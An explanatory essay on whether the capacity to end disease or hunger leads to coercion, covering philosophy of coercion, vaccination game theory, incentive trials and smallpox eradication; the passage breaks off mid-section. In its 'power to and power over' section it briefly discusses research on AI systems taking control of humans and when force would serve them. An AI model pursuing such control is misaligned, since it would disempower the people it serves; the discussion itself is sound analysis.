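# Does the power to end disease and hunger lead to coercion?

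## The argument and the terms it depends on

The claim that the power to end disease or hunger leads to coercion belongs to political philosophy and the ethics of public health. On this view, whoever gains the ability to end a great harm will eventually force the remedy on people who refuse it. For example, a health ministry with a good vaccine will make vaccination compulsory, and a rich country with surplus grain will override a local government that refuses it. The question comes up wherever a remedy depends on people who did not ask for it, as in eradication campaigns, vaccine mandates, population programmes, famine relief, plans to release genetically altered mosquitoes and, more recently, proposals for very powerful artificial intelligence (AI).

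The argument has no standard statement. Its steps turn up separately, in writers who may accept one and reject the next. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Someone gains the capacity to end a great harm. (Capacity means the ability to produce a technical solution, as distinct from the ability to make people accept it.)
2. Some people or governments refuse the solution.
3. Without them the solution fails, or leaves serious harm in place.
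4. No milder means will win them over.
5. The holder of the capacity then will, or should, use force.

Premise 5 does not follow from the first four, because a ministry could face exactly the predicament they describe and decide to live with the disease. It is a prediction about how people with such power behave if it uses "will", and a moral claim if it uses "should". A long record of forced vaccination would support the prediction but not the moral claim.

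Sometimes individuals decline a beneficial technology that is available to them, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the opt-out problem. With hunger, the refuser may be someone else, such as a government that turns away food its people would gladly eat. Solutions also differ in whether they need the refusers' cooperation. A cancer drug works just as well for everyone else when one patient declines it, but a person who declines a vaccine may help to keep an infection going. Premise 4 is probably the hardest to establish, because an official who turns to force early never learns whether patience or payment would have worked. Public health ethics has a rule called the least restrictive alternative, under which a measure may limit freedom no more than its aim requires. Anyone testing the argument against a historical case therefore has to ask who refused, whether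 the solution needed them, what the authorities did about it, and whether something milder would have worked.

### Four meanings of "inevitably"

The claim that capacity "inevitably" leads to coercion is false if "inevitably" means that capacity logically entails coercion. A chemist could find a cure, offer it to everyone, and leave alone anyone who refuses it, without any contradiction.

A more serious claim is that coercion is practically unavoidable, because anyone who holds such power faces pressures too strong to resist. Only historical evidence can refute this, but one clear case is enough. If the claim is that such power always leads to coercion, one campaign that met refusal and finished its work by persuasion refutes it. A weaker version is that force follows once persuasion has failed. Refuting that version requires a case in which someone ran out of milder means and still let the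 remaining harm continue.

Coercion is a human decision, so anyone who defends the practical reading also has to explain why people who could decide against coercion never do. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, similarly wrote that the deaths then occurring in East Bengal were not "unavoidable in any fatalistic sense", since human decisions could prevent them.

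Someone might mean instead that force is morally required. Examples of officials who held back cannot refute that claim, because those officials may have failed in their duty. A moral argument could refute it by giving a case in which premises 1 to 4 all hold and force would still be wrong.

The most modest reading of the argument is only that coercion is likely. One counterexample would not refute this, just as one long-lived smoker does not disprove the risk of smoking. A critic would need a fair sample of cases in which people refused a remedy, and would have to show that in most of them the holders of the remedy did not use force. Such a sample is hard to assemble because historians probably write more about campaigns that used force than about campaigns in which health workers persuaded people. A list of famous cases is therefore likely to exaggerate how often coercion happens.

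### Threats, offers and the baseline

For this argument, coercion means getting someone to do something by force, or by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener calls the first kind physical and the second volitional. Orderlies who hold a man down for an injection coerce him physically, and he need not do anything. Threatening to fine him for missing the injection is volitional coercion because it works through his own choice.

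Modern discussion of coercion by threat starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q when six conditions hold:

- P aims to keep Q from choosing some act.
- P communicates a claim to Q.
- According to the claim, if Q does the act, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
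- Q finds the claim credible.
- Q does not do the act.
- Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Nozick's definition leaves out direct force and threats that fail. Under it, the state has not coerced a man who pays the fine and stays unvaccinated. The definition would therefore exclude much of what happens in a health campaign. Some other philosophers count direct force as a means of coercion alongside threats, and some treat coercion as a technique that is present whether or not the target gives in.

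Threats are hard to tell from offers because the two have the same form. "If you do this, I will do that" could come from a robber or a shopkeeper. Nozick distinguished them using a baseline, the situation the recipient would be in without the proposal. Unlike an offer, a threat leaves the person who refuses it worse off than that baseline.

Nozick's best-known example has a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave now performs some task. If the baseline is what anyone would predict from past mornings, refusing leaves the slave no worse off and complying spares him pain, so the proposal is an offer. If the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery, refusing brings a beating that the slave should never have faced, so the same proposal is a threat. His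 rule for such conflicts was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him.

The rule does not always favour morality. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. We may suppose that the dealer morally ought to supply nothing. But the addict would prefer the usual sale, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat. Critics have objected to giving the recipient's wishes so much weight.

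The choice of baseline matters for policy. In a later postscript to his essay, Singer saw "a serious case" for refusing aid to countries that take no steps to slow their population growth, and for using aid to press other countries into taking them. He denied that this would coerce a sovereign nation, arguing that donors have no obligation to give aid that will not reduce starvation and that they force nobody to accept it. He is using a moral baseline, under which the country loses nothing it was owed. But suppose the country has received grain every year for a decade and has every reason to expect more. Compared with what it expected, the cut-off makes it worse off, and the donor's message becomes a threat. Singer's denial is therefore weakest where aid has become routine.

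Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion is wrong by definition. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only an illegitimate proposal can coerce. On non-moralised views, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot coerces him, and may be right to do so. Premise 5 has to use the non-moralised sense, because the moralised sense would settle by definition whether anyone should coerce a refuser.

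Premise 4 is also disputed, since payment looks like an obvious milder means. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, held that an offer coerces when it leaves a person no choice but to accept or suffer something unacceptable. David Zimmerman added that the person making the offer must also be actively keeping the recipient from a better situation. If a donor offers a starving man food on condition that he submits to some procedure, the offer is coercive by Feinberg's test, but by Zimmerman's only if the donor has helped to keep him hungry.

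### Paternalism and harm to others

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill made the classic objection to it in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that force against a competent adult is justified only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Mill allows anyone to reason with such a person, persuade him or plead with him, but not to compel him for his own good. The methods Mill allows are much the same as those that premise 4 assumes have failed.

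Singer applied the distinction in a column published in the Nepali Times in August 2021. He wrote that seat-belt laws are paternalistic but that he supports them because people are bad at protecting themselves against very small risks of disaster. Earlier government publicity campaigns had some effect, but they brought seat-belt use nowhere near the 90% or more now seen in the United States. This is some evidence for premise 4, though the comparison is loose because the current figure was reached after decades in which habits had time to change.

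Singer gave two reasons for compulsory vaccination against Covid-19. The first is the seat-belt argument again, that people who refuse the vaccine often regret it when it is too late. The second is that they also put others at risk, so compulsion does not violate Mill's principle. This second reason, like much of the ethics of mandates, depends on how far a given vaccine stops people from infecting one another.

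Neither idea fits a government that blocks food. Its officials are not refusing food for themselves, so overriding them is not paternalism towards them. They are harming others, which Mill's principle allows a society to prevent. But Mill wrote about what a society may do to its own members, so a foreign power that overrides a government by force needs further justification.

### Power to and power over

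"Power", like "inevitably", is ambiguous. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a working paper from the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, separates two meanings. "Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The cure may make her rich and so able to do many things, but it also gives patients power by making them well enough to get on with their lives, so she can gain power without anyone else losing it.

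Bales uses the distinction against a quick argument that AI systems will become powerful, that power for one party means less for another, and that humans will therefore lose theirs. The second step holds for illegitimate power over people, but the first is about power to achieve things, so the argument uses "power" in two senses. The argument from capacity to coercion can go wrong in the same way. Premise 1 is about power to end a harm, but premise 5 requires power over the people who refuse, because forcing them requires the means to control what they do. A laboratory can develop a vaccine without having police to make people take it. A government can also have power over people without the means to end the harm. According to Singer's column, Indonesia in February 2021 became the first country to make Covid-19 vaccination mandatory for all adults, but it did not have enough vaccine to carry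 out the law.

Bales describes several real links between the two kinds of power. Gaining the power to do something may use up resources that others then lack. Once someone has that power, they can use it to gain control over people, or to change the world in ways others have to live with. The sole maker of a scarce drug, for instance, could set conditions on who receives it. But these are extra steps, and anyone who relies on them has to show that they occur.

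Even a party that holds power over others may have little use for force. Bales thinks it "far from inevitable" that force is the best way for AI systems to obtain human labour or head off human resistance, since war harms even the victor, the victims may retaliate, and trade can secure much the same benefits. He adds that an AI system has a motive to control people only within a middle range of ability. A weak system could not do it, and a very strong one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. Something similar may hold for remedies. If a treatment protects everyone who takes it, whatever their neighbours do, the reason for forcing the neighbours to take it disappears, and premise 3 fails.

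Power over people is not always objectionable. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. A community gives a comparable kind of consent when it agrees to a health measure that individual members cannot refuse, though those who voted against it may not think they consented.

### What a duty to help permits

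The "should" in premise 5 is appealing largely because of the idea that people who can end a great harm must do so. Singer wrote the most influential version of this idea in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Donors could have given the rest. Britain, for example, had given £14.75 million but had already spent more than £275 million developing the Concorde airliner.

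Singer's argument has two main premises. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer adds that distance makes no moral difference, and neither does the presence of other people who could help but do not. It follows that giving to famine relief is a duty, although most people think of it as charity. Singer favoured this strong version of the principle, under which people should give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. He also offered a weaker version, under which we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally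 significant.

All of these obligations fall on the helper. In Singer's essay, the people who refuse to do their part are the rich, so if his argument supports compelling anyone, it supports taxing them to fund foreign aid. The child in his pond example does not refuse to be saved, so the example does not settle what to do when a competent adult refuses rescue.

The wording of the principle leaves the same gap. Singer lists "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that cancel the duty. A reader who thinks it wrong in itself to force treatment on a competent adult can accept the whole argument and conclude that the duty ends when the adult refuses. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, will not recognise that limit and must weigh the harm force does against the harm it prevents. Singer leaned towards utilitarianism but wrote the essay for readers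 who might not share it.

A strong duty to help can count against a helper who sets conditions. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, discusses his case of a rescuer who bargains with a drowning man. The rescuer is making an offer if people normally let strangers drown, but a threat if they normally save them. If the baseline is instead what morality requires, and Singer is right that rescue is owed, then help with conditions is always a threat. The duty that was meant to justify pressure on the recipient then makes that pressure coercive.

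Premise 5 therefore follows from the duty only if a person who ought to help may also force help on those who decline it. When Singer defended compulsion in 2021, he argued that people misjudge small risks and that the unvaccinated endanger others. He did not derive compulsion from the duty to aid. The first reason applies only where refusers are mistaken about their own interests, and it depends on accepting paternalism. The second is compatible with Mill, but it covers only refusals that endanger others.

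## Whether vaccination by choice can be enough: a model and field experiments

The more infectious a disease is, the less refusal a vaccination campaign can tolerate. Epidemiologists measure infectiousness with R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 5 and four of every five people are already immune, each case infects one person on average instead of five, and the number of cases stays level. If slightly more people are immune, the disease dies out. The immune share above which this happens is called the herd immunity threshold. In the simplest model it equals 1 − 1/R0, which *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* derives by the same reasoning. The threshold is 80% when R0 is 5, and about 93% for measles, whose R0 is roughly 15.

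With an 80% threshold and a fully effective vaccine, one person in five can go unvaccinated. Premise 3, that the solution fails without the refusers, is therefore true only when refusers and people who can't be vaccinated for medical reasons together make up more than a fifth of the population. If the vaccine protects only nine in ten recipients, a campaign has to vaccinate 89% of the population to make 80% immune, so only 11% can go unvaccinated.

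### The vaccination game

The best-known argument that too few people would choose the vaccine without pressure comes from *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004). The paper treats vaccination as a mathematical game, in which each parent's best choice depends on what other parents do. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) restates the model step by step.

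A self-interested parent compares the harm she thinks the vaccine would do with the harm she thinks the disease would do, multiplied by the chance that her child will ever catch it if unvaccinated. Let r be the perceived harm of the vaccine divided by the perceived harm of infection. If r is 0.1, parents think the vaccine is a tenth as bad as the disease, so they vaccinate when the chance of infection is above 10% and refuse when it is below.

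That chance depends on coverage, p, the share of children who receive the vaccine. Bauch and Earn assumed that the vaccine works perfectly, that children receive it before they can meet the infection, and that the disease circulates at a steady level. At a steady level each case infects one other person on average, so a share 1/R0 of the population is still susceptible. These people are all unvaccinated, and the unvaccinated make up 1 − p of the population, so the fraction of the unvaccinated who are still susceptible is 1/(R0(1 − p)). In this model the same fraction never catches the disease, so an unvaccinated child's chance of infection is 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)).

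Coverage settles where this chance equals r. If the chance were higher, more parents would vaccinate, and if it were lower, fewer would. Game theorists call such a resting point, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, a Nash equilibrium. Setting the chance of infection equal to r and solving for p gives the coverage that self-interested choice reaches:

p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

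For a disease with an R0 of 5, and so a threshold of 80%, the formula gives these results:

| Perceived cost of the vaccine relative to the disease (r) | Coverage reached by choice (p*) | Shortfall from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 2.2 points |
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 0.2 points |

Voluntary vaccination falls short of the 80% coverage needed to eliminate the disease whenever r is above zero. At that coverage an unvaccinated child would run no risk, so the last few parents would have no selfish reason to accept even a tiny risk from the vaccine. They would do better to free-ride on the protection that other people's vaccinations provide. This result is the best formal support for premise 3, because it shows how a perfectly effective remedy can fail to end a disease when everyone is free to decline it.

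But the same table counts against premise 5. A safer vaccine lowers r, and the shortfall shrinks quickly as r falls. A health ministry with a safer vaccine therefore has less reason to compel anyone, so more capacity can reduce the pressure to coerce.

The improvement helps only if parents believe in it, because r measures perceived risk. Bauch and Earn concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake most for diseases that spread easily, such as measles and whooping cough, and that coverage is relatively hard to restore after a scare, even if the perceived risk falls a long way. If parents come to think the vaccine is riskier than the disease (r above 1), uptake in the model drops to zero. The drop is largest for the diseases that needed the highest coverage.

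In this model, the shortfall equals the share of the whole population that catches the disease at some point in life. Without a vaccine, that share would be 80%. Choice alone brings it down to 2.2% when r is 0.1 and to 0.2% when r is 0.01. A health ministry trying to control the disease might call that a success, but a campaign to eradicate it has failed and must keep vaccinating every generation of children. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to satisfy when the aim is eradication.

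The model is also less realistic when the shortfall is very small. Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected, while the vaccine killed roughly one in a million, so a parent who judged both risks correctly would have an r of about 0.000003. With an R0 of 5, the shortfall would be fewer than 70 people in a population of 100 million over a lifetime. In the equations, an infection can persist at that level indefinitely, but a real one would soon die out when some patient happened to infect nobody. So if many people refuse a vaccine this good, careful free-riding is unlikely to be the reason. They may distrust the vaccinators, object on religious grounds, or believe the vaccine is far more dangerous than it is.

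The economists Pierre-Yves Geoffard and Tomas Philipson had earlier reached a similar result by looking at demand over time. Their paper *Disease Eradication* (1995, published in the American Economic Review in 1997) studied why private demand makes a disease hard to eradicate. People want a vaccine less as the disease becomes rare, and someone whose neighbours are all protected gains nothing by paying for it. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* describes voluntary programmes as potential "victims of their own success" for the same reason. Parents who have never seen a case of diphtheria may also underestimate how bad it is, which raises r even though the vaccine has not changed.

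### What a payment or a fine would have to cover

The model also shows how large a payment would be needed to replace compulsion. Suppose parents regard the risk and trouble of the vaccine as equivalent to losing $50, and the disease as equivalent to losing $500, so that r is 0.1. With an R0 of 5, coverage settles at 77.8% without any payment. To hold it at 79%, where an unvaccinated child still has a nearly 5% chance of infection, a government would have to pay about $26. At 80% the chance of infection is zero, so the vaccine no longer benefits the child and the payment has to cover the whole $50. A smaller payment leaves coverage below 80%. For example, $40 brings it to 79.6%.

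A $50 fine for refusing would have the same effect on these parents as a $50 payment for vaccinating, since they only compare the two outcomes. So in the model, a payment can achieve whatever a fine can, and premise 4 is false. The difference is who pays. In a country with a million births a year, a $50 payment to the parents of 800,000 children costs $40 million. About 778,000 of those children would have had the vaccine anyway, so the government spends $1,800 for each additional vaccination. A fine costs the treasury nothing beyond enforcement and brings in revenue. This may explain the appeal of mandates better than the idea that nothing else works. It also changes the moral question, because a government that fines parents to avoid the expense of paying them has a milder option and has chosen not to fund it.

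The calculation assumes that all parents have the same r. In reality, some welcome the vaccine and others would refuse it at almost any price. Eradication at an 80% threshold requires only the most willing four-fifths, so a payment has to persuade the least willing parents in that group but not the remaining fifth. If more than a fifth of parents would refuse at almost any price, payment fails and premise 4 holds.

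In the model, compulsion raises total coverage only when it reaches more children than parents would have vaccinated by choice. If a government compels the parents of half of all children to vaccinate, the other parents see less disease and vaccinate less, and total coverage returns to 77.8%. If people do respond to falling risk in this way, a mandate that applies only to nurses or to one province may displace voluntary vaccinations.

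*The Vaccination Game* (2005), an economics working paper, distinguishes the subsidy that is best for society from the subsidy that ensures eradication. These can differ because the last few vaccinations may cost more than they are worth. The paper also gives a condition under which voluntary vaccination eradicates a disease, and notes that the game may change radically if the vaccine is not completely effective. Each vaccination with a perfect vaccine weakens other people's reason to get vaccinated, but an imperfect vaccine can have the opposite effect, because a vaccine that sometimes fails is worth more when fewer people nearby are infectious. A temporary push might then be enough to tip uptake from low to high.

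The *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication* describes a 2020 study that used a game-theoretic model to conclude that eradicating polio would require mandatory vaccination. A model of this kind can show that too few self-interested people will choose vaccination if nobody tries to influence their choice. To conclude that a mandate is necessary, one also has to show that people are as self-interested as the model assumes, and that payments, easier access and persuasion could not raise vaccination enough.

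### Do people choose as the model assumes?

In Bauch and Earn's model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but real people mostly meet their families, classmates and colleagues. Someone whose neighbour falls ill has good reason to seek a vaccine, even if the disease is rare nationally. *A simulation analysis to characterize the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) reports that voluntary vaccination can eradicate a disease when people meet through contact networks, even where the random-mixing model makes this impossible. If the people around each case choose to be vaccinated, the effect is similar to that of smallpox workers containing outbreaks by vaccinating around known cases.

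Contact networks do not always raise voluntary coverage. Tjikundi and Broom applied the game to recorded contacts among 86 people in a village in Malawi, who had about eight contacts each on average. Voluntary coverage was higher than in a randomly mixing population with the same average number of contacts when r was below about 0.39, and lower when r was above it. Even where coverage was higher, the village was not necessarily closer to stopping the disease, because networks in which some people have many more contacts than others also need higher coverage to hold infection down. Tjikundi and Broom assumed that parents respond to the average risk in the village and ignore their own contacts, so the model leaves out the reaction to a sick neighbour.

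The assumption of pure self-interest is easier to test. In *Nash versus Kant*, De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2024) surveyed parents in six countries about measles and its vaccine. From the parents' beliefs, they calculated how many would vaccinate if each thought only of their own child and took other parents' choices as given. Actual vaccination was higher in all six countries. It was closer to the rate expected of parents who ask how they would like it if everybody acted as they did, which the study calls Kantian behaviour, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In a second survey, in France and the United States, many parents gave herd immunity as a reason to vaccinate, whereas a free-rider would treat it as a reason not to.

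This is good evidence against the purely selfish model but weaker evidence for the Kantian one, because other motives could also raise uptake. Some parents probably follow their doctor's advice. De Donder and colleagues say that none of the six countries enforced a legal requirement when the children received their vaccines. But American states require vaccination for school, with generous exemptions, and some parents may have complied to avoid the trouble of claiming an exemption.

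Concern for others may not be strong enough to raise voluntary vaccination to the level that is best for society. De Donder and colleagues summarise a 2012 influenza study in which Shim and colleagues used a survey to estimate that people gave the risk of infecting someone else about a quarter of the weight they gave to their own risk. Purely selfish choice would have produced 27% coverage, 19 percentage points below the 46% that was best for society. This degree of altruism would have raised coverage by 7 points, to 34%.

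Israel provided an unusual test of voluntary vaccination in 2013, after routine sewage sampling showed that wild poliovirus was spreading in the south of the country. Children there had received an injected polio vaccine that protected them from paralysis but did not stop them from passing on the virus. The health ministry asked parents to give children under ten an additional oral vaccine, which would block transmission but not benefit the children themselves. Within a few weeks, 79% of them had taken a dose. Wells, Huppert and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel*, found that a model in which some parents care about other people was about 17 times more likely to produce this coverage than a purely selfish one.

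Their survey makes the result less encouraging. Only 55% of parents understood that the campaign was meant to protect others, and about 79% gave self-interest as their main reason for vaccinating. Even among those who understood the purpose, 67% said their main reason was fear of polio or protecting their own child or family. Wells and colleagues estimated that 38% of the population both understood the campaign and acted partly for others, valuing others' welfare at about 59% of their own. If the remaining parents had also understood, coverage might have fallen, because the self-interested ones would have learned that their children did not need the drops. In the model, better understanding risked lowering coverage unless at least 77% of informed parents were willing to act for others. The campaign was voluntary, but it succeeded partly because parents misunderstood it. A government that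 knowingly relied on such a misunderstanding would be manipulating parents, which Mill's allowance for reasoning and persuasion does not obviously cover.

People also copy one another's vaccination choices. Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018) note in *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* that imitation in earlier models could push coverage even below the level self-interest would produce. With a different rule for how readily people switch to someone else's choice, they obtained coverage close to the best for society. This theoretical result depends so heavily on one assumption that it is of little use to a ministry until someone measures how people actually copy each other. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, concludes that free-riding motives influence vaccination, but so do trust, social norms and misinformation, and that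 no single game fits every disease.

### Trials of convenience, payments and reminders

Many unvaccinated people have not refused vaccination. The clinic may be far away or closed when they arrive, or they may put off going. For them, the milder means in premise 4 include opening the clinic on time, and field trials can measure how much that affects vaccination rates.

The best-known trial took place in the rural Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India. In *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 134 villages to three groups. The first group had a reliable immunisation camp once a month. The second had the same camp, and parents who brought a child also received a small gift of raw lentils, with metal plates as a further reward. The third had neither the camp nor the gifts. By comparing immunisation among 1,640 children aged one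 to three, they could separate the effect of a reliable service from the effect of the gifts.

The gifts roughly halved the average cost per fully immunised child, from $55.83 in villages with camps alone to $27.94 in villages that also offered gifts, according to *Improving Immunization Rates Through Regular Camps and Incentives in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Banerjee and Duflo helped to found. A nurse costs the same whether ten children come or thirty. If the two kinds of camp cost about the same to run, the gifts at least doubled the number of children who completed their vaccinations. Some of the parents who stayed away from a reliable free camp evidently had no firm objection, since a bag of lentils was enough to bring them. But coverage could still be far below any herd immunity threshold, so the saving does not by itself show that gifts can stop a disease.

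Price can matter even more than gifts. *Nudging toward vaccination*, a review of trials and surveys, cites a Chinese survey in which 34.2% of young children had an influenza vaccine where it was free and 3.1% where it was not. The survey compared places and was not an experiment, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The same review describes an American study that gave parents of infants vouchers for free or discounted whooping cough vaccines, along with a video featuring the singer Jennifer Lopez. Awareness of the disease rose, but uptake stayed very low in every group.

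The clearest evidence on cash comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 just as their age groups became eligible for a Covid-19 vaccine. They offered a randomly chosen group 200 Swedish kronor (about $24) to have a first dose within 30 days, and used the national vaccination register to check who did. In the control group, 71.6% had the vaccine in that time. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points. Payment did not backfire in this trial, although critics had warned that it might make the vaccine look dangerous or displace people's wish to protect others.

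Softer methods had less effect. Campos-Mercade and colleagues asked some participants to list four people who would benefit from their vaccination, others to write persuasive arguments, and others to take a quiz on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. Together these exercises raised vaccination by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. Reminders made no clear difference either. The exercises were brief and took place online, so better persuasion might still work, whether from a family doctor or from an AI system that can answer a person's particular doubts.

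The Swedish figures also show how much of the problem was delay. In the control group, 83.2% said they intended to have the vaccine within 30 days, nearly 12 points more than actually did. A small payment can give people who are putting it off a reason to act this month. But this is expensive, because the payment also goes to everyone who would have been vaccinated anyway. For the trial's incentive group, it works out at about $430 for each additional vaccination. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that the money passes from the government to its citizens and so is not lost to society, and they think the policy is probably cost-effective.

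Winning over people who are set against a vaccine is much harder. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated people in Germany in April 2021 whether they would have a Covid-19 vaccine for sums between nothing and €10,000. Willingness rose significantly only at €3,250 or more. Promising vaccinated people the same freedoms as people with a negative test had no effect. The payments were hypothetical, so the Swedish trial is the better guide to behaviour. But the large sums fit the model's prediction that a payment must cover the whole perceived cost of the vaccine, which may be very large for someone who fears it. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, a review, reports increases of 4.2% to 9% for Covid-19 vaccines, mostly from studies that measured intentions. The effect was larger on people who called themselves undecided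 than on those who refused.

Results also vary by place. *The Influence of Financial Incentives on Vaccination Hesitancy*, a 2025 review of nineteen studies, reports that incentives reduced hesitancy in developing countries, while responses in the United States varied widely. The *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence* reports that cash transfers in Zimbabwe did not significantly increase the number of fully vaccinated children. Mobile teams were already bringing vaccines to villages there, so money could do little to improve access. Officials also often paid families who had not met the conditions for payment.

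For premise 4, the trials suggest that an official who sees 70% coverage should not assume that the other 30% have refused, because some will get vaccinated if the service improves or if they receive a small reward. None of these trials shows that better service or rewards can persuade committed refusers at a price a government would pay. Whether that matters depends on how many such refusers there are and how far coverage is from the threshold.

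### Is it coercive to pay very poor people?

Payments tend to work where money is short. The *Realist Synthesis* notes that the schemes it covers operated in poor communities so that the incentive would make a material difference. The sums can be tiny by rich-country standards. In Kenya, Gibson, Ochieng and colleagues (2017), in *Mobile phone-delivered reminders and incentives to improve childhood immunisation coverage and timeliness*, tested text-message reminders alone and with payments of 75 or 200 shillings, about $0.90 and $2.35. Someone might object that a mother who needs two dollars badly enough is not free to turn them down. If so, payment is also a form of coercion, and premise 4 survives because payment is not a milder means.

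This objection fails in the ordinary case on Nozick's account of threats and offers. A mother in Rajasthan who ignores the camp has as much food as before it arrived, so the gift of lentils is an offer rather than a threat. Feinberg's test is harder to pass, but a family that can manage without the lentils has an acceptable, if poor, alternative.

Ethicists have a separate worry about undue inducement, which is an offer so attractive that it leads someone to take a risk they would reject on calm reflection. It involves no threat. The concern comes mainly from medical research, where volunteers may accept a real danger for money. It applies poorly to a well-tested childhood vaccine that is good for the child. It applies better when the benefit goes mostly to others, as with Israel's oral polio drops, or when the vaccine is new and its risks are uncertain. The hardest case is a parent who believes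 the vaccine is dangerous but accepts it to feed the family. The decision may turn out well for the child, but the parent has acted against her own judgment because she is poor.

There is little evidence on whether payments distort people's judgment. In the Swedish trial, the payment had similar effects on people of different incomes and education levels, which suggests that it did not work mainly by exploiting need. A later paper, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, matched the same participants to records of their second doses, for which they received no payment, and surveyed their morals, perceptions and feelings. It concluded that the payment had no unintended negative consequences. But $24 means little to most Swedes, and these findings may not hold for a family living on a few dollars a day.

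Another objection to paying people to be vaccinated is that it is unfair. If a government offers everyone the same sum, poor people will accept it more readily than rich people. The fifth of the population that can safely go unvaccinated will then be disproportionately rich, and will enjoy herd immunity while poorer people bear any risk from the vaccine. That would be unjust if the vaccine were only a burden, but it matters less when the vaccine also benefits the person who gets it. A trip to the clinic may also cost a labourer a day's wages, an expense that a salaried parent hardly notices. Refusing to pay poor people in order to protect their freedom of choice would leave them to bear that expense themselves.

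An offer can still become a threat depending on the details of the scheme, such as when a donor attaches new conditions to routine aid. If a district officer tells families they must vaccinate their children to keep a food ration they already receive, the threat meets even Zimmerman's stricter condition, because the officer is the one keeping food from them.

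## Smallpox in South Asia, 1973–1975: force at the end of an eradication campaign

Smallpox in India killed at least one in five of the people who caught it, according to *India and the Himalayan Area*, a chapter of the official history that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 1988. In 1962 India began a programme to eradicate the disease by vaccinating enough people to reach a herd immunity threshold. The programme had more than 13,000 staff, and its vaccinators went from house to house, aiming to reach at least 80% of the population.

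It did not eradicate the disease. By 1966 vaccinators had given about 60 million first vaccinations and 440 million revaccinations, according to the University of Michigan Library's *Smallpox in India, pre-1972*, so nearly nine in ten doses went to people who had already been vaccinated. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of 118 publications on the smallpox campaign, quotes a complaint that vaccinators kept returning to easily reached groups, such as schoolchildren, and missed many other people. India reported about 56,000 cases in 1962 and 84,000 in 1967.

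Even very high vaccination coverage could fail to stop smallpox. In Central Java, Indonesia, a 1969 survey found that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet there were over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Cohen gives smallpox an R0 of 3.5 to 6, which puts the simple herd immunity threshold between 71% and 83%. But that formula assumes that people mix at random, and the roughly one million unvaccinated people in Central Java probably lived close to one another.

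### Search and containment

The campaign replaced mass vaccination with searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. Smallpox suited this approach because even schoolchildren could recognise the rash, and people without symptoms very rarely carried the infection. In June 1973, Indian and WHO staff planned to send more than 100,000 local health workers from village to village. Each search would take seven to ten days and be repeated every month in the most heavily infected areas. When searchers found a case, a team would vaccinate the patient's immediate contacts, then a wider ring of people.

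A ring could be small. According to *Zero Pox!* (2023), a KFF Health News podcast episode that interviews former smallpox workers, the epidemiologist Steve Jones had to vaccinate the 20 or 25 households around each infected home in Bihar, India. At six people per household, that is at most 150 people. India reported 188,003 cases in 1974, more than in any other year since at least 1950 except 1951. Even if every case had needed its own ring, the teams would have had to vaccinate about 28 million people, or 5% of the population. The true figure could be higher because many cases went unreported, or lower because several patients often shared a ring.

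Each refusal near a case matters more under this method. Suppose a patient would infect five people, all within those 25 households. An average resident then has a one in thirty chance of catching smallpox from that patient, whereas only about one Indian in 3,000 had a reported case in all of 1974. People who fell ill often travelled long distances to their home villages, so a contact who hid from the vaccinators could start an outbreak that nobody knew to look for.

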